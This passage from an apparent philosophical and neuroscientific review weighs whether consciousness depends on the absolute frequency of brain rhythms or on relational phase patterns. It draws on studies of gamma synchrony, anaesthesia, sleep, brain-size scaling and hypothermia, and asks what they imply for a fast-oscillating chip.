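These findings suggest that the balance of detuning and coupling is important to coordination in brains, and that the exact frequency can change a good deal without ending vision. They are much weaker evidence about a change by a factor of 25 million. For that, a relational theorist has to rely on the rescaling argument, which shows that the fast network has the same phase relations as the slow one, but not that it has the same experience. A recording played at double speed also keeps every ratio between its notes, yet it sounds an octave higher. The relational theorist can answer that it sounds higher only because the listener has not sped up as well. This is a good answer if experience depends entirely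 on relations within the system, but the frequency theorist denies that it does.

### Frequency chauvinism

The phrase "frequency chauvinism" comes from a dispute about neuroscience, not machines. Nunez and Srinivasan (2010), in *Scale and frequency chauvinism in brain dynamics*, complained that researchers overemphasized gamma oscillations and recordings from inside the skull. They started from Singer's idea that synchrony binds features together, but pointed out that most of the power in scalp recordings lies below about 15 to 20 Hz, and that these slower rhythms have many confirmed links with conscious experience. They added that signals take about 30 milliseconds to travel along the longest axons. That is more than a full cycle at 40 Hz but less than a third of a cycle at 10 Hz, so long connections favour slow rhythms.

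Dalal, Vidal and colleagues replied in *Spanning the rich spectrum of the human brain*. They agreed that neuroscientists should study every scale and several frequency bands, and that it would be foolish to rely only on high frequencies or only on recordings from inside the skull. But they disputed the claim that gamma was getting too much attention. They counted publications since 2007 and found that each band's share roughly matched its share of the power in scalp recordings of people at rest.

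This count is a fair answer to a complaint about how much attention gamma gets. It doesn't help decide which rhythms matter to consciousness, because a rhythm's power and its popularity with researchers are poor guides to what it does. Dalal and colleagues were defending a field of research, not a theory of consciousness. Nunez and Srinivasan claimed only that slow rhythms correlate with consciousness.

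Nunez and Srinivasan objected to favouring one brain rhythm over others, so calling it chauvinism to require a chip to oscillate at 40 Hz extends the phrase beyond its original use. Someone could agree with them and still insist that every conscious system needs several rhythms at brain-like frequencies. Their delay argument is more useful to a relational theorist, because it depends on the ratio of delay to period. In a system with delays of 1 nanosecond, the same argument would favour a 300 MHz rhythm over a 1.2 GHz one.

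More recently, *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* has questioned the common practice of filtering brain signals into frequency bands and assigning a cognitive function to each. The paper is about how brain regions coordinate to produce behaviour, so it too leaves open what consciousness requires.

### Defining gamma by its circuit

A frequency band can be a poor indicator of what even a single patch of tissue is doing. Fernandez-Ruiz, Sirota and colleagues (2023), in *Over and above frequency*, point out that one circuit can produce gamma at different frequencies as its inputs change. An electrode can also pick up two rhythms of similar frequency from different circuits. Ray and Maunsell (2011), in *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, found that activity between 80 and 200 Hz, often called high gamma, could occur separately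 from the gamma rhythm. This activity appeared to come largely from spikes near the electrode.

Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore propose defining a gamma oscillation by the circuit that generates it and the circuit whose currents the electrode detects. They compare this with spike sorting, in which researchers separate a mixed recording into the spikes of individual neurons. On their account, a gamma rhythm does not inherently serve any particular cognitive function. It also appears in sleep and under anaesthesia, so it does not indicate any one brain state. They offer this as a way to classify brain rhythms, not as a theory of consciousness.

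Their proposal weakens the frequency view because it treats 40 Hz as a changeable property of a circuit. But it does not directly imply the relational view, since two circuits could have identical phase relations and still count as different sources of gamma because they consist of different cells. By this standard, a chip could have gamma at 40 MHz if the circuit is defined only by its arrangement of excitation and inhibition, but no chip could have it at any frequency if the definition includes the cells and their receptors.

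### Clocks, yeast and power grids

The most obvious objection to the relational view is that phase locking is too common. Gupta and colleagues list yeast cells, the heart's pacemaker cells, fireflies, superconducting devices, electrical power networks and applauding crowds among the things that synchronize. Their speeds differ by several orders of magnitude. *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) applies the Kuramoto model to the whip-like tails that cells use to swim, and the model's threshold for a Lorentzian spread is the same 2γ we used for the neurons. If phase locking at any speed is enough for consciousness, all of these systems are conscious.

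Specifying a frequency would not avoid the problem. Power grids run at 50 or 60 Hz, within the gamma band, and a large grid keeps generators synchronized across thousands of kilometres. A frequency theorist needs some other reason to deny that the grid is conscious, and the relational theorist may be able to use the same reason.

Proponents of the relational view can answer the power-grid objection by claiming only that synchrony is necessary for consciousness, since power grids may lack something else that consciousness needs. Singer's group made no stronger claim, and the gamma synchrony in anaesthetised cats suggests that a stronger one would be false. However, this makes the relational view much less informative. We could use it to conclude that a chip's speed does not disqualify it from being conscious, but not to determine whether it is conscious.

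Another option is to accept that synchronized clocks have some very simple experience. As panpsychists, Hunt and Schooler could accept this more easily than most. Anyone who does not already accept panpsychism would probably take it as a reason to reject the view.

### Rich and changing patterns

Most relational theorists would reply that consciousness needs a pattern of the right kind. Two pendulum clocks on a shared support have only one steady arrangement, or perhaps two. The scene with the ball and the van has six features, which can be grouped in 203 ways. A network that can form any of these groupings, and switch between them as the scene changes, has far more possible phase patterns than the clocks. Power grids have many parts, but engineers work to keep them all in one pattern.

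In a metastable system, synchronized groups repeatedly form and break up without settling permanently. *Metastability and Inter-Band Frequency Modulation in Networks of Oscillating Spiking Neuron Populations* studies this behavior in simulated neurons. A theory can require metastability without specifying durations in seconds, because it can measure them in cycles. Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues note that strong gamma typically comes in bursts of 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is two to four cycles at 40 Hz. A chip oscillating at one gigahertz could match the brain's number of cycles by forming and dissolving groups every two to four nanoseconds.

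But one drawback of this reply is that the plain Kuramoto model no longer qualifies. Yeung and Strogatz report that if the natural frequencies cluster symmetrically around a single peak, r always settles to a constant value in simulations, although nobody had proved that it must. Delayed coupling can keep r changing. In one of their simulations, 24 identical oscillators with delayed coupling split into clusters that moved back and forth relative to one another, so r rose and fell. This is more change than the plain model produces, but it is still a simple repeating pattern. A relational theorist needs to specify how much variety is enough, and there is no obvious threshold.

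The view may also leave out too much by ignoring amplitude. According to Gupta and colleagues, Kuramoto derived his equation by assuming that each oscillator returns to its normal amplitude so quickly that only its phase matters. But gamma bursts in the brain vary in amplitude, and cross-frequency coupling often works by changing the amplitude of the faster rhythm. If amplitude affects experience, phase relations are not all that matters, and the view has to cover patterns of amplitude as well. This is a modest change, since time rescaling preserves those patterns too.

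The main difficulty for this view is explaining what "rich" means. A thousand uncoupled metronomes with slightly different tempos pass through an enormous number of phase patterns without settling into one, but few people would call them conscious. To exclude them, a relational theorist can require that the oscillators influence one another, or that their groupings carry information the system uses. The first requirement leads towards IIT and the second towards functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. But a circuit that does not oscillate could in principle meet either requirement. A theorist who holds that synchrony itself matters therefore has to explain what it adds to the same organisation without oscillation.

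## Which kinds of synchrony accompany consciousness in brains

Experiments on brains can establish which kinds of synchrony come and go with experience, though they can't settle what synchrony would do in a chip. If gamma rhythms accompanied every experience and slower rhythms never did, the frequency view would have some correlational support. If experience followed a particular arrangement of phases at any frequency, that would support the relational view.

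### Seen and unseen words

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, showed 15 volunteers a word for 33 milliseconds, with a patterned mask before and after it. The brightness of the masks determined whether the word was visible. About half a second later a second word appeared, and the volunteers judged whether it was the same as the first. They were right 94.5 per cent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 per cent when it was invisible, which is no better than guessing. Brains evidently still process invisible words, because 20 people in a separate test classified a word 15 milliseconds faster when an invisible word with a related meaning came just before it.

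To measure phase locking between two electrodes, Melloni and colleagues calculated

PLV = |(1/N) Σ_n exp(iΔ_n)|

where N is the number of trials and Δ_n is the phase difference between the electrodes on trial n. Like r in the Kuramoto model, this is the length of an average arrow, but each arrow stands for a phase difference instead of a phase. If one electrode leads the other by 90 degrees on every trial, the value is 1, just as it would be with no lead at all. If the difference is random, the value is close to 0 (about 0.1 with 80 trials).

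Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase locking in the gamma range (50 to 57 Hz) was stronger for visible words than for invisible ones. Many of the phase-locked electrode pairs linked the back of the head with the front. The strength of the gamma rhythm at individual electrodes did not differ between visible and invisible words.

Recordings from higher visual cortex also count against local gamma as a marker of awareness. People are more likely to report seeing a degraded picture if it is clearer or if they have seen it before. In one experiment that varied both factors, the reports changed with both, but local gamma activity changed only with clarity.

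These results suggest that the pattern of synchrony matters more than its frequency, but only within gamma. Melloni and colleagues searched from 10 to 100 Hz and found the earliest difference in the gamma band, so a frequency theorist can reply that experience needs long-distance locking at gamma frequencies. The evidence is also modest. The p-value was 0.044, and the researchers tested a range that their search had picked out, so a chance result is more likely than that figure suggests. Melloni and colleagues leave open whether the brief synchrony is itself the correlate of awareness or only triggers the processes that produce awareness.

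### Rhythms around a perceptual switch

In binocular rivalry, what people see switches while the images stay the same, whereas in the word experiment the masks had to change. Doesburg and colleagues analysed recordings from nine people and found gamma bursts, at 35 to 45 Hz, roughly 570 and 250 milliseconds before people pressed a button to report a switch. Prefrontal and parietal regions took part in both bursts, and their gamma rhythms were more strongly phase-locked during the bursts than in the trough between them. A right temporal area that processes complex patterns took part only in the later burst, as did the left motor area, which controls the hand that pressed the button.

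Doesburg and colleagues conclude that a network for consciousness reassembles itself once per theta cycle and can take in a new percept each time. They support this with their finding that gamma strength depended on the phase of a 6 Hz theta rhythm in four of the regions. But the two bursts are about 320 milliseconds apart, which corresponds to 3 Hz, in the delta band. A 6 Hz rhythm would have put another burst midway between them, where the scalp recordings had their trough. Using that trough as the baseline also made activity in the bursts likely to look raised. The experiment also didn't include button presses without a switch, so part of the later burst could reflect preparation for the press.

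Abhilash Dwarakanath and colleagues (2023), in *Bistability of prefrontal states gates access to consciousness*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys during binocular rivalry. They inferred what the monkeys saw from the reflexive eye movements that follow a drifting pattern, so the monkeys didn't have to press buttons. Bursts at 1 to 9 Hz became more common shortly before a spontaneous switch in perception. During stable perception, bursts at about 20 to 40 Hz synchronized the neurons that responded to the perceived image. The paper calls these faster bursts beta, although their range extends into what is usually called low gamma.

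In this experiment, a slow rhythm accompanied changes of content and a faster one accompanied stable content. An earlier study, *Desynchronization and rebound of beta oscillations*, complicates this pattern. It describes recordings from the same part of the brain in two macaques, made while one image suppressed another. Beta activity at 15 to 30 Hz fell and then recovered in the same way whether the neurons at the electrode preferred the visible image or the suppressed one. Beta power in a patch of prefrontal cortex is therefore a poor guide to whether the content that patch represents is conscious. However, Dwarakanath and colleagues found that the timing of spikes relative to beta did depend on the percept.

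The frequencies reported so far are near 40 Hz in the visual cortex of squinting cats, 50 to 57 Hz across the human scalp, 35 to 45 Hz in human rivalry and 20 to 40 Hz in monkey prefrontal cortex. These rhythms are all fairly fast, but they span 20 to 57 Hz, partly because the studies differ in species, brain area and method. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a 2017 review, found a large literature on gamma but little evidence that delta or theta plays a role in conscious vision itself.

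### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Researchers who can choose among many frequencies, brain areas and time windows in a small experiment can easily find some synchrony that accompanies awareness. The Cogitate Consortium tried to prevent this by getting rival theorists to commit to predictions before anyone analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people: 120 tested with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

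The two theories were IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that content becomes conscious when a network of widely connected neurons, many of them in prefrontal cortex, amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Neither theory is based on a particular frequency, so both sides had to name a frequency range to run the test. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* acknowledges that the early workspace models did not predict which frequencies would change, and that they treated long-distance synchrony as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

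The participants saw plainly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. IIT's proponents predicted that areas that respond selectively to faces or objects would synchronize with the early visual areas V1 and V2 in the gamma band for as long as the picture was shown. Workspace theorists predicted that the selective areas would synchronize briefly with prefrontal cortex in the gamma or beta band, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

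The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. It compares the phase difference on each trial with that on every other trial, and is related to the measure Melloni and colleagues used by

PPC = (N × PLV² − 1)/(N − 1)

The correction matters when there are few trials. With N trials, random phase differences give an average PLV² of 1/N, which can be mistaken for weak synchrony, but an average PPC of zero.

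Neither prediction succeeded on this measure. Synchrony between the selective areas and V1/V2 increased only at 2 to 25 Hz and for less than 0.75 seconds. Most of the increase came from the response each picture evokes. A picture that triggers a similar wave in two areas will align their phases even if neither area influences the other. The intracranial electrodes detected no content-specific phase locking with prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. MEG detected some for faces, but it was again early, at low frequencies, and mostly due to the evoked response.

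The strength of this evidence against gamma synchrony varies with the recording method. Ferrante and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the absence of an effect with how well they fit its presence. A factor above 3 is commonly treated as substantial evidence. For gamma synchrony in MEG, every factor in favour of absence exceeded 3. For the intracranial comparison with V1/V2, the factors ranged from 1.15, which is very weak evidence, to 4.9. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

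Ferrante and colleagues then tried a second measure, which they had not preregistered for this purpose, that detects whether the *strength* of activity in two places rises and falls together. With this measure, face and object areas were connected to prefrontal cortex in the gamma range during the period that workspace theorists had predicted. Object areas were also connected to V1/V2, but only briefly. The paper's summary describes these results as synchronization between frontal and early visual areas, but the analysis paired each of them with the face and object areas, not with each other. Two rhythms can also strengthen together without a steady phase difference, so the positive result does not show phase locking.

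This result is less damaging to synchrony theories than to IIT. Ferrante and colleagues say that synchrony theory does not share IIT's prediction, and Crick and Koch had already allowed in 2003 that a percept might outlast the synchrony that helped it reach consciousness. The result counts more strongly against the view that synchrony must continue for as long as an experience does. The faces stayed visible for up to a second and a half, much as Revonsuo's subjects kept seeing their three-dimensional figure after the 40 Hz activity had stopped.

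IIT's proponents made two main replies. First, they argued that sustained synchrony was harder to find because few electrodes sampled early visual cortex and the final analysis also included sites whose activity was not sustained. Second, they said they may have named the wrong frequency range. In IIT, the parts of a percept have to be causally connected, and synchrony is only a likely sign of that. Slower rhythms might reflect broad interactions better than gamma does, and the experiment did find synchrony at 2 to 25 Hz.

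The first reply is reasonable. The second is consistent with IIT, whose rule for choosing a temporal grain doesn't specify a frequency, but IIT's proponents chose gamma in advance and suggested the lower range only after seeing the data. The slow synchrony was also brief, and the evoked response explained most of it. Supporting the revised prediction would take a new experiment. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride et al., 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice, where experimenters can record from early visual areas much more densely than in humans.

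### Pictures that produce little gamma

The choice of pictures may also have mattered. Dora Hermes and colleagues recorded from the surface of human visual cortex and reported in *Stimulus dependence of gamma oscillations in human visual cortex* that striped patterns produced a strong, narrow peak between 30 and 80 Hz, while visual noise and many natural images did not. People could still see and recognise these pictures, so Hermes and colleagues concluded that gamma oscillations are "not necessary for seeing". Every picture did produce a broadband response, a non-rhythmic increase in activity across a wide range of frequencies.

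Nicolas Brunet and colleagues, including Singer and Fries, disputed this in *Gamma or no gamma, that is the question* (2014). They had recorded strong gamma in monkeys that were looking freely at natural pictures. Hermes and colleagues replied that the stimulus matters, and in 2019 they published a model that predicts the strength of gamma from how unevenly a picture drives neurons that prefer different orientations. Stripes drive one orientation much more than the others, while a photograph of leaves drives them all to a similar degree. The model's predictions were accurate for 86 images, few of which produced much gamma. Hermes and colleagues suggested that gamma is a sign of gain control, by which neurons adjust their sensitivity, rather than a basic way of transmitting visual information.

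The disagreement is partly about how much gamma is enough. A surface electrode averages over a very large number of neurons, so it could miss small groups firing in step. A defender of gamma can appeal to such groups, but nobody has measured this synchrony for those pictures. The relational view faces this difficulty too. If someone can see a photograph while visual cortex produces only irregular, broadband activity, there may be no steady phase relations for experience to depend on, at 40 Hz or any other frequency.

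### Strong synchrony without consciousness

In deep sleep, also called slow-wave sleep, cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence about once a second. Large populations do this nearly together, which produces the slow waves. The cortex is then far more synchronized than during wakefulness, if synchrony is measured by how many neurons fire and fall silent together. Yet people woken from deep sleep often report having had no experience.

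People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams. In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2017) woke sleepers many times during the night and compared awakenings with and without dream reports. In both REM and non-REM sleep, slow activity in the back of the cortex was weaker before awakenings with a dream report. Comparing awakenings within one stage of sleep avoids some of the differences between sleeping and waking. The result also suggests that the location of slow waves matters, since a person can dream while slow waves occur in many parts of the brain.

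Absence seizures are an extreme case. A child stops talking, stares for several seconds and then carries on, usually without noticing the gap. During the seizure, large waves at about 3 Hz appear in step across both hemispheres. But some of these seizures interfere with behaviour much less than others. Jennifer Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired consciousness in patients with absence seizures*, found stronger electrical activity and larger changes in blood flow in seizures that disrupted a child's responses than in those that did not. Both kinds have the 3 Hz rhythm, so its frequency does not explain the difference.

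Alpha rhythms, like slow rhythms, can also occur without consciousness. Propofol, the most common anaesthetic, produces an alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz that is coherent across the frontal cortex. *Windows to Consciousness* describes how synchronous alpha is at the back of the head during waking and moves to the front as the drug takes effect. In rats, according to *Thalamic T-Type Calcium Channels as Targets for Hypnotics and General Anesthetics*, propofol synchronizes alpha between the thalamus and prefrontal cortex, and coherent delta follows at deeper levels of anaesthesia. Coherent loops between thalamus and cortex are therefore not enough for consciousness, whatever their role in Llinás's theory.

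Frontal alpha does not appear to cause unconsciousness, either. *Windows to Consciousness* notes that infants under inhaled anaesthetics lack coherent frontal alpha until about ten months of age. In *Delta oscillations phase limit neural activity during sevoflurane anesthesia*, 12 volunteers received sevoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, with and without ketamine, and the results suggested that coherent alpha is not fundamental to maintaining anaesthesia.

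Gamma oscillations can persist under anaesthesia. In mice under isoflurane, flashes of light still trigger gamma oscillations at 20 to 60 Hz, with consistent phase from one flash to the next. Under propofol this consistency is much weaker, although the mice are just as unresponsive. Ketamine increases fast rhythms. *Substance specific EEG patterns in mice undergoing slow anesthesia induction* reports that in people, a burst of gamma marks the loss of consciousness under ketamine, and stable beta and gamma oscillations follow.

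But ketamine is a doubtful example of gamma without consciousness. In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues reported that volunteers anaesthetised with ketamine described vivid dreams after waking, whereas those given propofol or xenon described nothing. Mice under isoflurane are a better example, as are the anaesthetised cats in which Singer's group first found gamma synchrony. Even in these cases, experimenters infer unconsciousness from the dose and the lack of movement, because mice and cats cannot report dreams.

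Requiring coupling between rhythms of different frequencies, rather than a single rhythm, raises a similar problem. Doesburg and colleagues emphasised coupling between theta and gamma, but in an experiment on rats, the anaesthetics propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all increased coupling between delta and slower gamma rhythms. If coupling matters for consciousness, it must also matter which rhythms are coupled and where.

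### Phase relations under anaesthesia

*Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness and awakening by antagonist* concludes that the oscillations during anaesthetic-induced unconsciousness seem to be unique to each drug. If so, an effect on phase that the drugs share would be more interesting than any of the frequencies.

In *Convergent effects of different anesthetics on changes in phase alignment*, Bardon, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) looked for a common effect on phase alignment by giving monkeys ketamine and dexmedetomidine, which act on different receptors. They recorded from an upper and a lower region of prefrontal cortex in both hemispheres. According to MIT's Picower Institute, where the group works, phase locking increased substantially when the two animals lost consciousness, especially at low frequencies. The phase differences also changed, with the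 upper and lower regions within a hemisphere moving out of alignment and the two hemispheres becoming more closely aligned than when the animals were awake. Earl Miller, the study's senior author, said that one could barely tell from the phase shifts which drug an animal had received.

The size of the shift depended on distance. The phase of low-frequency waves shifted by 20 to 30 degrees across the 2.5 millimetres of a single electrode array. At that rate, two regions 20 millimetres apart would differ by 160 to 240 degrees, which is roughly opposite in phase. A wave travelling steadily across the cortex would produce this pattern.

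Slow rhythms that are out of phase could greatly reduce the time that two brain regions are active together. Under propofol, neurons tend to fire only during a limited part of each slow cycle. Suppose that two regions are each active for 30 per cent of the cycle. If they are in phase, they are active together 30 per cent of the time. If their phases are unrelated, the overlap falls to 9 per cent on average. If they are perfectly phase-locked but in opposite phase, they are never active together.

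This is probably the best evidence so far that the pattern of phase relations matters more than the amount of synchrony. But it is a correlation in two animals, and it doesn't support the simpler idea that alignment goes with consciousness and misalignment with its loss, because the hemispheres became more aligned when the animals lost consciousness. Miller's group does not yet know whether propofol has the same effect. Since the change was mainly at low frequencies, a frequency theorist can argue that the animals lost consciousness because slow rhythms took over, and that this also caused the phase differences.

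Reviews from 2026 also describe changes in pattern under propofol. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that connections between frontal and parietal areas weaken, while those in early auditory and visual areas can remain relatively intact. According to *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, propofol also uncouples the gamma activity that carries signals up to higher areas from the alpha and beta rhythms that carry signals down. These findings fit the view that consciousness requires exchange between distant areas, but the balance of frequencies also changes in each case.

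### Why frequency and pattern are hard to separate

The states compared so far differ in several respects at once:

| State | Prominent rhythms | Spatial extent | Variety of patterns | Response to outside events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Mixed, including gamma | Local groups, with brief long-distance locking | High | Strong and specific |
| REM sleep with dreams | Mixed, mostly fast | Local groups and wider networks | High | Weak |
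| Deep sleep | Mostly below 4 Hz | Waves that sweep across much of the cortex | Low | Brief and mostly local |
| Propofol anaesthesia | Slow waves and frontal alpha | Alpha coherent at the front, slow waves out of step | Low | Early sensory responses partly survive |
| Absence seizure | About 3 Hz | Both hemispheres | Very low | Usually absent or slowed |

REM sleep separates responsiveness from the other properties, since dreamers have experiences while responding weakly to the outside world. No row separates frequency from variety, because states with rich experience have fast rhythms that form many different groupings, and states without it have slow rhythms that involve large populations in the same few patterns. Based on this table alone, frequency and variety explain consciousness equally well.

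Long connections favour slow rhythms, as Nunez and Srinivasan argued, so slow rhythms tend to spread. Slow rhythms also limit how often patterns of synchrony can change. If a synchronised group takes three cycles to form, about thirteen can form in a second at 40 Hz, but one takes three seconds at 1 Hz. A relational theorist can avoid this difficulty by counting patterns per cycle instead of per second. But deep sleep probably has less variety by that count too, because each slow wave resembles the last.

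The window view offers another explanation of the same facts. Take the two regions that are active for 30 per cent of each cycle. Each falls silent for 700 milliseconds per cycle at 1 Hz and for 17.5 milliseconds at 40 Hz. If the brain combines events over a window of 100 milliseconds, the 40 Hz silence fits within the window, while the 1 Hz silence lasts seven times as long as the window. The phase pattern and the fraction of time spent silent are the same in both cases. On this account, slow waves abolish experience because they are slow relative to the window, and they would not do so in a brain that combined events over several seconds.

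To test the frequency view against the relational view, an experimenter would need a brain with slow rhythms and a rich, changing pattern of phase relations. The experimenter would have to slow the rhythms while preserving the number of cycles per change in the pattern, the delays as fractions of a cycle and the balance between detuning and coupling. A frequency theorist would expect experience to disappear once the rhythms left the required range, while a relational theorist would expect it to survive. A real-time theorist would expect disruption only if the slowed brain could no longer keep up with its surroundings. To distinguish this last effect from the others, the experimenter would also have to slow the events the subject sees and allow more time for a report.

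The complementary experiment would hold the frequencies and their strength constant and scramble only the phase relations. If awareness survived, that would be evidence against the relational view. Engel and colleagues saw little prospect of doing this cleanly in vertebrates. The comparison of seen and unseen words approximates this experiment, since gamma was equally strong for both. But nobody scrambled the phase relations, so the difference in synchrony could have been a result of seeing the word rather than its cause.

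Experiments on binocular rivalry with flickering images come closer to controlling the frequency directly. Each eye's image flickers at its own rate, and the brain regions that respond to it follow that rate. In work that Doesburg and colleagues review, synchrony between regions at an image's flicker frequency increased when that image became visible and fell when it disappeared. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* (Bock, Fesi and colleagues, 2019) used the method with ten people whose percepts lasted between 1.2 and 4 seconds on average. An experimenter can swap the two flicker rates, or replace both, and check whether long-distance synchrony still follows the percept.

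If synchrony driven by a flicker tracks a percept, then synchrony can track a percept at a frequency the brain does not generate itself. That would be a problem for a theory that ties each content to a 40 Hz rhythm. It would not refute the claim that the brain needs a 40 Hz rhythm somewhere, because a flicker adds a rhythm without removing the existing ones.

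## What happens when brain rhythms run faster or slower

No one can change the speed of everything in a brain by the same factor, but evolution, cold and electrical stimulation each change the speed of some processes.

### Small and large brains

Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of about 17,000. If they all had the same shape, the largest would be about 26 times as long as the smallest, and a signal travelling at the same speed would take 26 times as long to cross it. If rhythms slowed in proportion, a 40 Hz rhythm in the smallest brain would run at about 1.6 Hz in the largest.

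Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, report that the speed of brain rhythms changes little across mammals, despite large differences in brain size. Alpha waves and sleep spindles, which are short bursts of waves during sleep, have nearly the same frequency and shape in every mammal they compared. Even hippocampal ripples, among the fastest rhythms, slow only from 160–180 Hz in mice to about 110 Hz in people.

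Larger brains compensate for longer distances mainly with faster axons. An axon insulated with myelin conducts signals at a speed roughly proportional to its diameter, but thickening every axon would make the brain enormous, so evolution has thickened only a few. Most axons connecting the two human hemispheres are less than 0.8 micrometres across, while the thickest 0.1 per cent can exceed 10 micrometres.

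Large brains need faster axons to keep gamma rhythms synchronised between the hemispheres. In a mouse, the hemispheres are 5 to 10 millimetres apart (Buzsáki and colleagues print micrometres, evidently by mistake), and a signal travelling at 5 metres per second covers that distance in 1 or 2 milliseconds. In a person, the distance is 70 to 140 millimetres, so the same signal would take 14 to 28 milliseconds, which is more than half a cycle at 40 Hz and possibly a whole one. The extra wiring takes up a lot of room, with white matter rising from 6 per cent of the neocortex by volume in hedgehogs to over 40 per cent in people.

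The main exception is theta in the hippocampus, which runs at 6–10 Hz in rodents, 4–6 Hz in carnivores and 1–4 Hz in people. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus works as a single module whose cells connect over long distances, so its signal delays grow with its size. About 5 cycles of 40 Hz gamma fit into a rodent's 8 Hz theta cycle, and about 16 fit into a person's 2.5 Hz cycle. If rats and people are both conscious, a relational theorist can't claim that consciousness requires a fixed number of gamma cycles per hippocampal theta cycle.

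There are two competing explanations for why mammals of different sizes have similar brain rhythms. A real-time theorist can say that all mammals have to react to the same events, such as falling branches, with muscles of similar speed. Buzsáki and colleagues note that myosin and actin, the proteins that make muscles contract, have kept largely the same properties across mammals. The biophysical explanation is that mammals build their oscillators from similar receptors and membranes. Both explanations predict the similarity, and both could be partly right.

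Buzsáki and colleagues favour a functional explanation. They argue that nervous systems can change their timing when needed, since breathing rhythms range from 0.5 a minute in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. This is weak evidence about gamma, because even a mouse's breath lasts 600 milliseconds, far longer than the receptor and membrane delays that set the gamma period. Evolution could therefore change the breathing rate without changing those delays.

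The thick axons are better evidence. Similar receptors would explain why local rhythms have similar frequencies, but not why large brains have fast long-distance connections. The benefit of speed seems to have outweighed the resources these connections need. However, natural selection favors animals that react in time, and a slower animal might starve even if it were just as conscious.

### Cooling a brain

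Cold slows nearly every chemical process in a neuron, so it is the closest natural approximation to time rescaling. Biologists describe the effect with a coefficient called Q₁₀, the factor by which a rate increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If a rhythm has frequency f₀ at temperature T₀, its frequency at temperature T is

f = f₀ × Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10)

The review *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* puts the brain's average Q₁₀ at about 2.3. If rhythms followed this value exactly, cooling a brain from 37 to 32 °C would slow them by a factor of 1.5. A 40 Hz rhythm would drop to 26 Hz, and a 10 Hz rhythm to 6.6 Hz.

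Some nervous systems do behave like this. In 2010, Eve Marder's group took the nerve circuit that drives a rhythm in a crab's stomach and warmed it from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm became about four times faster, but each group of neurons kept firing at almost the same phase of the cycle. This gives relational theorists a very good example of living tissue that keeps its pattern while changing its speed. But few people would call the circuit conscious, and in later experiments its rhythm broke down at higher temperatures.

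Temperature affects brain rhythms less consistently in mammals. In 1995, Tom Deboer and Irene Tobler reported that a 1 °C change in brain temperature shifted EEG frequencies above 10 Hz by about 1 Hz, which is roughly what a Q₁₀ of 2.3 predicts for a 12 Hz rhythm. *Changes in SedLine-derived processed electroencephalographic parameters during hypothermia* reports a much smaller shift in heart-surgery patients. Their spectral edge, the frequency below which nearly all the EEG's power lies, fell by about 0.2 Hz for each degree of cooling. Temperature also doesn't explain every natural change in human rhythms. In *Circadian variation of EEG power spectra in NREM and REM sleep*, Dijk (1999) concluded that the daily variation in sleep rhythms dissociates from body temperature.

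Deeper cooling interrupts brain activity instead of simply slowing it. In *The Human Burst Suppression Electroencephalogram of Deep Hypothermia*, Westover, Ching and colleagues (2015) studied 11 patients whom surgeons cooled before stopping their circulation. The patients' EEG alternated between bursts of activity and near-silence. As they got colder, the silences lengthened and the bursts became shorter and weaker, but the mix of frequencies within the bursts stayed the same. The researchers explain this with two processes, a fast one that produces the waves and a slow one, linked to the brain's energy supply, that switches them on and off.

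With further cooling, the bursts stop too. According to *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals*, the EEG usually falls silent at 16 to 20 °C, although oesophageal temperatures at that point have ranged from 7.2 to 23.1 °C. Slowing all brain activity by the same factor would never produce such silences on its own.

These patients were under anaesthesia, so their recordings can't show when cold alone would have ended awareness. Many mountain rescuers use a staging system that gives a rough estimate of body temperature from a person's condition. Someone who is alert and shivering is probably between 32 and 35 °C, someone with impaired consciousness between 28 and 32 °C, and someone who is unconscious below 28 °C, though individuals vary a good deal.

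As a person cools, memory fails before consciousness does. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* cites a finding that people at 34 to 35 °C lose about 70 per cent of the information they would normally retain. Someone that cold may therefore be conscious but later remember little of it, so researchers would have to question people during the cooling as well as afterwards.

The first stage is the most useful for comparing the four views. If gamma follows a Q₁₀ of 2.3, a shivering person at 32 °C who can still answer questions would have a gamma rhythm near 26 Hz, well below the 35 to 75 Hz that Crick and Koch proposed. That would count against a strict frequency view even for brains. But this is a projection, and the rhythm might instead keep its frequency and lose strength. In *The neurophysiological effect of mild hypothermia in gyrencephalic brains*, an experiment on animals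 with strokes, fast rhythms in the undamaged hemisphere collapsed over several hours at about 32 °C, while slow ones at first stayed strong. Settling the question would require recordings from people who are cold but awake. *Neurophysiology of brain temperature dysregulation in humans* (2026) finds 7 to 37 times less research on brain temperature than on other basic measures of the brain's physiology.

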